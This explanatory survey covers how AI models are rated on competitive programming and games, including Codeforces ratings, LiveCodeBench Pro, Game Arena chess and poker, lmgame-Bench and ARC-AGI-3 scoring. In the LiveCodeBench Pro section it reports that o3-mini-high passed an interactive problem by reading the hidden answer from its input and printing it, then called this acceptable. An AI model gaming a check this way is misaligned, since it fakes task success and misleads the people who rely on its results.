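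Zheng, Dong and colleagues also had no access to the official tests. Language models generated most of their 13,691 test cases and wrote the programs that check answers when a problem has several correct ones. Weaknesses in the tests could let wrong programs pass and raise the ratings. This makes the exact ratings less reliable, but it is less likely to explain the differences between them, because the same tests applied throughout. The study shows that unreported choices can produce a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek-R1's two ratings, but not which choices produced that gap.

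A system's rating also depends on how it selects its submissions. OpenAI rated the model it had adapted for the 2024 IOI at 1,807. With the same model, rejecting every program that failed the public example tests raised the rating to 2,092, and adding the rest of the selection procedure raised it to 2,214. Li and colleagues report a similar effect in three models from 2026, which had ratings between 2,700 and 2,850 on their own and at least 3,000 inside a system that plans, tests and tries to break its own programs.

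### LiveCodeBench Pro

For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests. They captured the problems during the contests, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists then labelled each problem by the skills it requires.

The researchers estimate a model's rating from which problems it solved and which it failed, without using the contest standings. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating d, chosen so that a person rated d has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. A model with rating r should therefore solve it with probability 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)). The researchers look for the r that best fits the model's results. They call the method Bayesian because it also includes a *prior*, a bell curve of plausible ratings, which keeps the estimate finite if the model solves everything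 or nothing.

Ignoring the prior, the best rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. Suppose a model solves a problem rated 1,600 and fails one rated 2,000. At a rating of 1,800, it would have a 76% chance of solving the first and a 24% chance of solving the second. These add up to one expected solve, so its rating is 1,800. On a fixed set of problems, the rating depends only on how many the model solves, so it would also be 1,800 if the model had solved the harder problem and failed the easier one.

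Because ratings adjust for difficulty, they are useful for comparing a model's results on sets of problems that are not equally hard. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use a technique called two pointers and 37% of those that need a data structure called a segment tree. Its rating was nevertheless higher on the segment tree problems (2,495, compared with 1,923 for two pointers) because they were much harder.

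The method also removes the effect of speed. Quan and colleagues assumed that a model submits within the first minute of a contest, so it never loses points for time. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that such an assumption adds 200 to 300 points to the rating. Whether this bonus should count depends on the claim the rating is meant to support, as with AlphaStar's speed.

The original results are from the first half of 2025, with one program per problem and no tools:

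| Model | Easy (up to 2,000) | Medium (2,000–3,000) | Hard (above 3,000) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1,777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1,442 |

OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts. To measure how much the extra attempts contributed to the difference, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-medium, a version that reasons for less time, up to ten attempts per problem. Its rating rose from 1,793 to 2,334. They attribute most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points to tools, which let a model compile and test its code. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and the difference in reasoning time, the choice of contests and any speed bonus could account for part of the gap.

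The medallists' labels showed that models did well on problems that call for known techniques or patient derivation, such as segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming. Most models were rated below 1,500 on greedy, game-theory and constructive problems, which often depend on one unexpected observation. In one game, for example, two players repaint a row of red and blue cells. The values repeat every 34 cells, so the solution takes about twenty lines of code, but a contestant first has to think of computing the results for short rows and looking for a pattern.

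The team also examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors than the people did in the logic of its algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it. It also failed on the problem's own example inputs 45 more times, partly because it couldn't run its code. The comparison covers only failures, in equal numbers, so it shows how the mix of errors differed but not how often each side made them.

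In interactive problems, a program has to query a judge's program to find the answer. On one of these, o3-mini-high wrote a program that checked whether its input included the hidden answer and, if so, printed it. The input does include the answer in a mode that contestants use to test one another's solutions. The model described this as an acceptable way to pass.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 were still significantly weaker than human grandmasters. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran newer models on the benchmark, again with one program per problem, and averaged eight runs. GLM 5.2 solved 83.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.2%, and NVIDIA's small Nano-CC 71.6%. The 2025 percentages are consistent with there being 71 problems in each of the two easier tiers, so o4-mini-high solved about 68% of those problems, and a smaller share overall because of its failures on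 the hard tier.

The two sets of results may not cover the same problems, because the organisers keep adding new ones. An overall percentage also doesn't show how many hard problems a model solved. Problems that were new in 2025 had been public for a year or more by the 2026 tests, so some of the gain could come from memory. But memory can't explain the results at live contests such as AtCoder's 2026 final.

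### Contamination and weak tests in archived problems

Within hours of a contest ending, the problems, the official explanations and thousands of correct programs are online. If this material contaminates a model's training data, it inflates the model's pass rate. It can inflate the rating even more, because recalling the solution to one hard problem may rank the model above hundreds more contestants.

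The usual safeguard is to use contests held after the model's training data ends. OpenAI did this with contests from December 2023 and 2024. It also searched for near copies using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. However, outsiders have to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, and some developers don't publish one. In those cases Zheng, Cheng and colleagues checked that the company had released the model before the problems appeared, which is a firmer guarantee. A model with internet access must also be prevented from looking up solutions during the test.

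*Solvita* illustrates why readers should check contest dates against training data. Its models' training data very probably extends past the Codeforces rounds used to test them, 952 to 963, although Li and colleagues describe those rounds as later. Codeforces numbers its rounds in order, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes round 999 among contests from the first seven months of 2025, so rounds 952 to 963 were held earlier. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out in 2026. Their ratings of 2,700 and above may therefore partly reflect memory of the problems.

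Another approach is to look for signs of memorisation in the model itself. In *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) applied a test called Min-K to solutions to problems from CodeContests, an archive published with AlphaCode. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or symbol in a text. Min-K averages the lowest of these probabilities, on the theory that a text the model has seen contains few improbable words or symbols. They found that many lines of code matched known training patterns. This is suggestive at best for any single problem, because programmers often reuse the same routine lines, and a model can predict those without having seen the particular solution.

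Removing exact copies of test problems from the training data also leaves similar problems behind. By Baggio and colleagues' measure of text similarity, 81 of the 165 test problems in CodeContests had at least one similar problem among the 13,328 in its training set. Training on a similar problem is less serious than training on the answer to the test problem itself.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating dropped from above 2,300 to around 1,900 over successive contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. They suggest that problem setters had begun to target the weaknesses of AI models to stop people from cheating with them. The drops could also be a warning sign that the older problems were in the models' training data, which would produce the same pattern.

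Weak tests also inflate scores. Codeforces keeps most of its tests hidden, so many archives contain only the public examples and some generated cases. A program can pass these even if it is wrong or far too slow. According to figures from AlphaCode's developers, cited by Quan and colleagues, about 4% of the programs that passed all the tests in CodeContests still gave wrong answers, and about 42% exceeded the time limit. Each false pass counts as a solved problem in the standings.

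Some faults lower the score instead. In a sample of 100 Codeforces problems, Quan and colleagues found 30 that allow more than one correct answer. Codeforces uses a special checking program for each of these, but a benchmark that compares the output with a single stored answer will reject correct programs. Zheng, Dong and colleagues dropped 111 problems because they couldn't build a reliable checker.

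Quan and colleagues avoided both faults by having a bot submit the models' programs to Codeforces, so the models faced the same tests, checkers and hardware as the humans they were compared with. They allowed only eight attempts per problem, partly to avoid burdening the site. Their claim that the results are free of false positives is a little too strong, because contestants regularly find inputs that break accepted programs, and Codeforces adds these to its tests. Li and colleagues also checked problems where their own tests rejected a program that the official judge had accepted. Their tests turned out to be stronger in 16% to 20% of these problems, depending on the model. For comparing models with people, though, using the same tests for everyone matters more than having perfect tests.

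The programming language can also change a model's rating. When Quan and colleagues let models choose a language, nearly all of them used Python more than 95% of the time. Every model they compared got a higher rating when told to use C++, which runs faster than Python and accounted for about 80% of human submissions.

### What a report has to state

Two Codeforces ratings are comparable only if the conditions match, or if readers can tell how they differ. A report should therefore give:

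- **The model:** its exact version, reasoning setting and limit on output length.
- **The contests:** their names, dates and divisions, and the rule for choosing them.
- **Contamination checks:** the end of the training data, the model's release date, and any search for copies.
- **Attempts:** the number of programs generated and submitted per problem, how the system chose among them, their order, and whether it saw the judge's verdicts in between.
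- **Tools:** code execution, internet access and the rest of the harness.
- **Time:** whether the model took the contest in real time, and what penalty it received if not.
- **Judging:** the official site or a local copy, the source of the tests, the treatment of problems with several correct answers, and the programming language.
- **The calculation:** standings or problem difficulty, the exact formula, and the treatment of first and last places.
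- **Uncertainty:** the number of full runs and the spread between runs and between contests.

If a report gives a percentile along with a rating, it should say which group of people the percentile refers to. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 in the 11th percentile, but in Quan and colleagues' table of Codeforces users, a rating of 806 is in the 31st.

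## Language models playing chess, poker and commercial games

Researchers have returned to chess and poker to test language models, years after specialised programs surpassed people at both. One reason is that these games keep producing new positions, unlike archived Codeforces problems.

### From specialised players to general models

AlphaZero's rating measures how well it plays board games, which is what DeepMind built it to do. Language models are built mainly for writing, programming and answering questions, so researchers treat a model's chess rating as evidence of how well it plans and reasons more broadly.

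In August 2025 Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play against one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives the contamination and saturation of existing benchmarks as reasons. It adds that tests based on people's votes avoid both problems but depend on the voters' tastes. Games need no voters, and they get harder as the opponents improve. Google also conceded that the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model. The value of the chess results therefore depends on whether models that play better chess are also better at other things.

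A language model that plays chess better isn't always better at other work. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent ranking by chessbenchllm, uses models' games against one another and against engines of known strength to estimate how they would rate on the chess server Lichess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, has a rating of 1,643. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has 1,072 with its reasoning set to high, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Yet hardly anyone would choose the older model for other work. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct may have an advantage at chess because it just continues a text, and its training data probably included many written records of games.

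### The chess and Werewolf tests

OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first public event, a knockout among eight models, according to Chessdom. One bad match eliminates a player from a knockout, so Google based the rankings on an all-play-all format, in which every model meets every other many times. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each pair plays 40 chess games, with each model playing White in half of them. The open-source harness gives a model the current position and the moves so far as text. The model has no tools and no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it gets up to three more tries without being told what was wrong, and it loses the game if those fail too.

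A chess rating in Game Arena partly reflects how well a model keeps track of the board. Illegal moves were most common late in games, and the weaker models made more of them as their positions got worse. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a version that starts from 20 popular openings. It produced a similar ranking.

Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night, and the other six try to identify them through discussion and voting. One of the six, the Seer, can secretly learn other players' identities. Kelly (2026) argues in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the game tests the communication and negotiation skills that AI assistants need, and that it lets researchers study deception safely.

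A model's win rate in Werewolf is hard to interpret because it depends on the model's role and teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,500 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lowered its team's chances of winning when it was the Seer, perhaps because it couldn't share what it knew without attracting suspicion.

### Why poker takes so many hands

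In the poker test, two models play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and shares five public ones. The usual score is the number of big blinds a player wins per 100 hands, where a big blind is a standard compulsory bet. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the ten models tested in early 2026, at 46.6, followed by o3 at 29.7.

A strong player can easily lose a hundred hands in a row of bad cards. Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds. After n hands, the standard error of the winnings per 100 hands is 100 × 15/√n:

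- With 3,800 hands, it is about 24, which gives a 95% margin of ±48. GPT-5.2's lead of 17 over o3 would mean little.
- With 180,000 hands, it is about 3.5, which gives a margin of ±7.

An earlier experiment, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. Game Arena had about 180,000 per model, or 20,000 for each pair.

Game Arena also reduces the luck of the deal by playing every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped. Suppose one deal gives two aces to the first seat and two kings to the second. Model X wins 60 big blinds with the aces. In the repeat, model Y has the aces and wins only 40. X's lead of 20 over both hands is much better evidence of skill than its 60 from the first. Some luck remains, because the models may bet differently and so reach different situations with the same cards.

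The models play in blocks of 100 hands and can see the full history of the block, so they can adapt to an opponent. Both players' private cards become visible after every hand, even when someone folded. This speeds up learning about an opponent, but it removes some of the uncertainty of ordinary poker, where players often never see their opponent's cards.

A model can win more chips than another while winning fewer matches. xAI's Grok 4 came third by chips but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won much of its total from GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but still beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches.

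### The standings in November 2026

By November 2026, Game Arena covered 39 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines ten equally weighted games into one rating. Werewolf is not among them. The new games include checkers, bargaining and a team word-association game. The table shows the five highest-rated models and three others whose results vary especially widely.

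| Model | Combined rating | Chess rating | Poker rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (1st) | 1,648 (1st) | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (2nd) | 1,372 (5th) | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (3rd) | 1,315 (8th) | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (4th) | 1,437 (3rd) | 439 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (5th) | 1,245 (9th) | 412 (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 (8th) | 693 (26th) | 375 (6th) |
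| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 228 (10th) | 1,315 (7th) | 187 (27th of 28) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 (17th) | 1,343 (6th) | 0 (28th of 28) |

Each column has its own scale, and in chess and poker the weakest model gets zero. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon's 211-point lead implies an expected score of 77% against GPT-6 Astra. Its combined lead of 63 points over Gemini 4 Argon implies an expected score of only 59%.

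The combined rating hides large differences in a model's performance between games, as an average over Atari games does. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked last of 39 models in one of the ten games. It wrote more per turn in that game than in any other, so it may have hit a time or output limit rather than misjudged the positions.

The poker data stop on 8 October, so the top three models' ratings are based on nine games that exclude poker, while GPT-6 Astra's rating includes poker, its strongest game. Each block of 100 poker hands now counts as a win, draw or loss regardless of how many chips were won or lost, a change that would have hurt a player like Grok 4.

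The ratings also do not adjust for test-time compute. After adjusting for differences between games, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 28 cents per turn, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost 2.4 cents and got a rating of 278. Someone choosing a model to make many decisions might reasonably prefer GPT-6.1 Sol.

Plomecka and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, and Google's own models lead their ranking. The open harness makes this less worrying, as does the independent chess ranking, where Gemini 4 Carbon is also the top language model. Its estimated Lichess rating is 2,243, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867. The site converts Gemini's rating to a FIDE rating of about 2,130, the level of a strong club player. The Lichess estimate is based on only 13 games, so its 95% interval is wide, from 2,038 to 2,449.

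A complete all-play-all among 39 models would have been very expensive, so Plomecka and colleagues stop scheduling games between two models once it is clear which is stronger. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Fit ratings to the results so far in one game.
2. For each pair, estimate the confidence that the higher-rated model really is better.
3. If this exceeds 95%, reduce the number of games still to be played, down to none as it approaches 100%.
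4. Schedule more games for the remaining pairs.

This avoided about 62% of the matches and cut the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million, of which poker accounted for nearly three quarters. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played one another. It gave almost the same ranking using 1,462 of the 6,120 games. They have not run this check on the other nine types of game.

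### Whether a model should be allowed a chess engine

One objection to Game Arena is that it tests models under a restriction no sensible user would impose. A language model with access to a computer could run Stockfish, or write its own engine, and beat every model in the table. The objection has become stronger as models have improved at programming. GPT-6 Astra, for example, won NetHack with tools it wrote itself.

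Lifting the ban on tools would make chess useless for comparing models, because every competent model would run the same free engine and the ratings would mostly show which one set it up correctly. Asking models to write an engine would be more informative, but chess engines are so well documented that a model could reproduce much of one from memory. The ban keeps the test on reasoning, as a ban on calculators does in a mathematics exam.

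A rating earned without tools is weak evidence of how well a model works when tools are allowed. Kelly contrasts engines, which evaluate millions of positions per second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition and something like intuition. This contrast may be too simple for the newest models. Gemini 4 Carbon produces an average of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per chess move, which is enough for a lot of step-by-step calculation.

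### What a harness adds in lmgame-Bench

Game Arena's text harness lets models play without looking at a board, but most commercial games require them to look at the screen. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048, and Ace Attorney, in which the player is a defence lawyer. Without a harness, 40% of runs failed to beat random play, compared with 13% with the benchmark's full harness.

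The harness has two main modules, which the researchers could switch on and off. The perception module replaces the picture with text, such as a list of where each box and wall is. The memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Game and model | Neither | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
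| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro planned much better when they were given the positions of the boxes, so perception was their main obstacle. GPT-4o couldn't solve the puzzles with or without this information. In 2048, memory helped the weaker models most, but mostly by stopping them from playing worse than chance. GPT-4o improved by 36 points, which brought it to about the level of random play (mean 100.4, standard deviation 7.8).

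The full harness also includes OpenAI's o3, which wrote the lessons for the memory module and, in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, the descriptions of the screen. A weaker model's score with the harness therefore partly depends on o3's output. Most of o3's own leading scores come from single runs because repeating them was too expensive.

### What the games have in common with other tests

To find out which abilities its games measure, lmgame-Bench compared eight models' rankings on the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. It left out Super Mario Bros. because scores on that game varied too much. Sokoban rankings resembled those in mathematics and programming, while Ace Attorney rankings resembled those on a language test.

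These patterns are plausible, but they are based on only eight models. With so few, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, about five of which would be significant by chance even if nothing were related. Models that are stronger overall also tend to do better at everything, so two tests can correlate without needing the same skill. The developers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five groups of benchmarks. The fit for Sokoban was close (a correlation of 0.93), but a formula with six adjustable numbers can fit eight models closely even if the benchmarks and the game are unrelated. For 2048 the correlation was only 0.25.

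A training experiment gives better evidence, because researchers changed the model and measured the effect. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified version of Sokoban, and its success rate at that game rose from 11% to 24%. Its success rate also rose from 9% to 29.5% on a block-stacking puzzle it had not trained on, with the blocks drawn as a diagram. Mathematics scores did not improve, and scores on writing database queries fell from 25% to 17.5%. Practice at one spatial puzzle therefore helped with others, but there was no sign that the model's reasoning improved in general. In an online shopping test, training raised the model's score from 7% to 19%, but the untrained model reached 38% when the prompt didn't ask it to write out its reasoning, so changing the prompt helped more than training did.

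### Memorised scripts in Ace Attorney

Ace Attorney has the same story every time, and fans have published full transcripts. A model that has memorized which piece of evidence exposes a lying witness doesn't need to work it out. Researchers asked models to reproduce parts of the script and measured how closely the output matched the transcripts. The models that came closest also tended to score best in the game.

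This correlation alone doesn't prove that memory produced the scores, since a more capable model might both remember more and reason better. The researchers therefore hid the characters' names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. The correlation disappeared, and the new ranking agreed better with a separate assessment of how well the models had reasoned. This is fairly good evidence that memory had raised some of the original scores, but the instruction to reason may also account for part of the change in the ranking.

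They also tested for memory of Super Mario Bros. by asking models to put shuffled frames from the first level in order. A few did moderately well, but how well models ordered the frames had little connection with how far they got in the game. Board puzzles such as Sokoban have so many possible positions that the researchers considered memorisation negligible.

### Why Pokémon runs were hard to compare

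In Pokémon, the player explores a world and collects creatures to fight with. The early games became popular tests in 2025. *Lmgame Bench*, a conference presentation by Hu, Huo and colleagues, notes that developers included them in their reports on Claude 3.7, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude and Gemini had different help when playing Pokémon. In the best-known Claude run, on Pokémon Red, the harness marked the squares where Claude could walk and let it choose a destination without pressing every button. An independent developer's harness for Gemini, on Pokémon Blue, also kept a map of explored areas and let Gemini call on copies of itself with special instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Navigation is one of the hardest parts of the game for a language model, so the extra help could easily matter more than the difference between the models. In lmgame-Bench, a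 text description of the board alone quadrupled o4-mini's Sokoban score.

Completion times are also hard to compare. Google reported 813 hours for Gemini's first complete run and about half that for its second, but the developer had changed the harness during the first. The hours include the time a model spends computing, so faster hardware shortens a run even if the model plays no better. Counting actions avoids that problem, but the counts are comparable only if every harness defines an action the same way, since a single call to a route-finding tool can replace dozens of button presses.

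Several models have since finished a Pokémon game with this kind of help, so finishing one no longer distinguishes a model much. Hu and colleagues conclude that the battles are too easy for models and that navigating from raw images is too hard. Comparisons would be more useful if every model had the same tools and the same number of actions.

### Practice without improvement in Earthborne Rangers

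The research organisation Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether language models get better at a game by playing it, as people do. The game consists mostly of cards and text, so weak vision is not much of an obstacle.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the opening part of a board game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a list of all the cards and a map, and they could take notes. Their goal was to score as highly as possible in the final 20% of the playthroughs, so the rest were for practice. An experienced player scored 20 out of a maximum of 21, but that figure is one person's recollection of a single game. Epoch AI guesses that new players would score between 0 and 8.

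GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level. No model clearly improved with practice. The estimates are noisy, and GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

The models did not learn to conserve cards well or to explore many decks. The player's remaining cards also serve as health and time, and each point of "fatigue" removes one. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and can play about 15 rounds per in-game day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 per round, which left them fewer than eight rounds per day, while random play loses 3.5. Choosing a good deck can roughly double the maximum score, yet the models tried few of the 32 basic types. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through its remaining practice, playthroughs 21 to 24 of 30, to reach the ones that counted.

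Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide. The first version added only 2 to 3.5 points, which suggested that they couldn't use good advice either. A later version with more specific step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. This second result fits the narrower explanation that models can follow a good plan for this game but have trouble working one out from their own experience.

A different harness might also help, although a few informal tests with coding agents showed no significant gain. The newest models in the July 2026 report are GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it provides no evidence about GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra's use of its own notes in NetHack is some reason to expect it to do better at Earthborne Rangers, but NetHack is far better documented.

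### A large supply of new games

Earthborne Rangers will become less obscure as more people write about it. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose continually producing new test games. A language model writes a simplified version of a popular game from Apple's App Store or Steam, automated tests look for bugs, and a person plays it and asks for changes. This takes about half an hour per game. People can also invent variants with new rules. Ying and colleagues made 100 games and published only 10% of them, to limit contamination.

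The study compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

That percentage depends heavily on the method of averaging. Ying and colleagues raised every score below 1% to 1% and used a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A model that scores 1% on 35 games and 30% on the other 65 has an ordinary average of about 20% but a geometric mean of about 9%. The actual results were broadly similar to this example. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually scored 10–30% on the rest. The method prevents a few huge scores from dominating, as they can in Atari averages, but complete failures lower the average sharply.

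The pauses gave the models far more time than the people had, but the models saw a series of screenshots while the people saw smooth motion. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason the models did badly, because they did about equally badly on puzzles and turn-based games. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so by late 2026 the 8.5% result describes an earlier generation.

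Togelius, who argued for general game playing in 2016, still considers unfamiliar games the harder test. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes a more recent paper in which he and his colleagues argue that language models succeed at well-known games mostly with elaborate software made for each game. They say a generally capable system should be able to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They also regard programming as a game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that models have mastered through extensive training.

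The results of 2026 support only part of this. Gemini 4 Carbon reached the level of a strong club player at chess without elaborate software, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software for NetHack. However, people have been publishing advice on both games for decades. The results from Earthborne Rangers and AI GameStore fit the claim that unfamiliar games are harder, but newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these results can't settle whether learning a new game is still far beyond the best systems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, tests this more directly.

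## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of short puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. They can't look up advice, as they can for chess or NetHack, because the designers invented the games for the benchmark and keep most of them secret. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but it scores only about 70% with a harness that handles its memory differently.

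### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 aged

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One task might require filling in every enclosed shape, and another completing a symmetrical pattern. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

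Progress was slow at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 Kaggle contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train a model during the test. Language models improved sharply once developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In late 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described results from the company Poetiq as a sign that ARC-AGI-1 was effectively solved.

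ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. By that December, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best contest entry had reached 24%, the best commercial model 37.6%, and a system that Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro 54%. The foundation's *Results*, a list of scores for released models, shows Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Models thus reached nearly 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months of its launch, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had remained difficult for about five years.

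Better reasoning explains part of this, but familiarity probably helped too. A program can check the answers to these tasks automatically, so a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. The hidden tasks would then not be very new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the result as a new form of contamination. The evidence includes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them. That colour code is public, so the test shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the hidden tasks.

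### Games without instructions

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are therefore deliberately different from the public ones, and they are also harder. The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. Another 55 games are semi-private. ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over a network, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used for ARC Prize's Kaggle contest.

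In every game, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter, unlike in StarCraft II. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured parts. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

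Several design rules limit the value of outside knowledge and luck:

- The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early, such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside.
- If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games are probably too similar.
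- Random play must not beat any level after the first in a million actions.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. In all, 486 people tried 414 games, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, although a typical person would not solve them all.

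### Scoring by the number of actions

The score, called *relative human action efficiency*, depends on how many actions an agent needs when it meets a game for the first time. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the human reference is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. In the official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least about 4%.

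The human reference for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With an even number of people, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* dates this rule to 14 April 2026. Until then, the reference was the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could affect that reference too much.

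The same update raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that a good level can partly make up for a poor one. Later levels also count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is how an invented six-level game would work out:

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (156% without the cap) | 1 | 1.15 |
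| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 125 | 16% | 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.26. The weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 7.26/21, or 34.6%. (The formula printed in the foundation's paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132% on a level, but the text of the paper and the announcement both give 115%.)

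A second cap applies to the whole game. An agent that completes five of these six levels can score at most 15/21, or 71.4%, however efficient it was. A completed game can score at most 100%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

Squaring penalises wasted actions heavily, but it also favours uneven performance. An agent with an efficiency of 100% on one level and 20% on another scores 100% and 4%, an average of 52%. An agent with 60% on both scores 36%, although its average efficiency is the same. ARC Prize chose squaring because it considered half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person.

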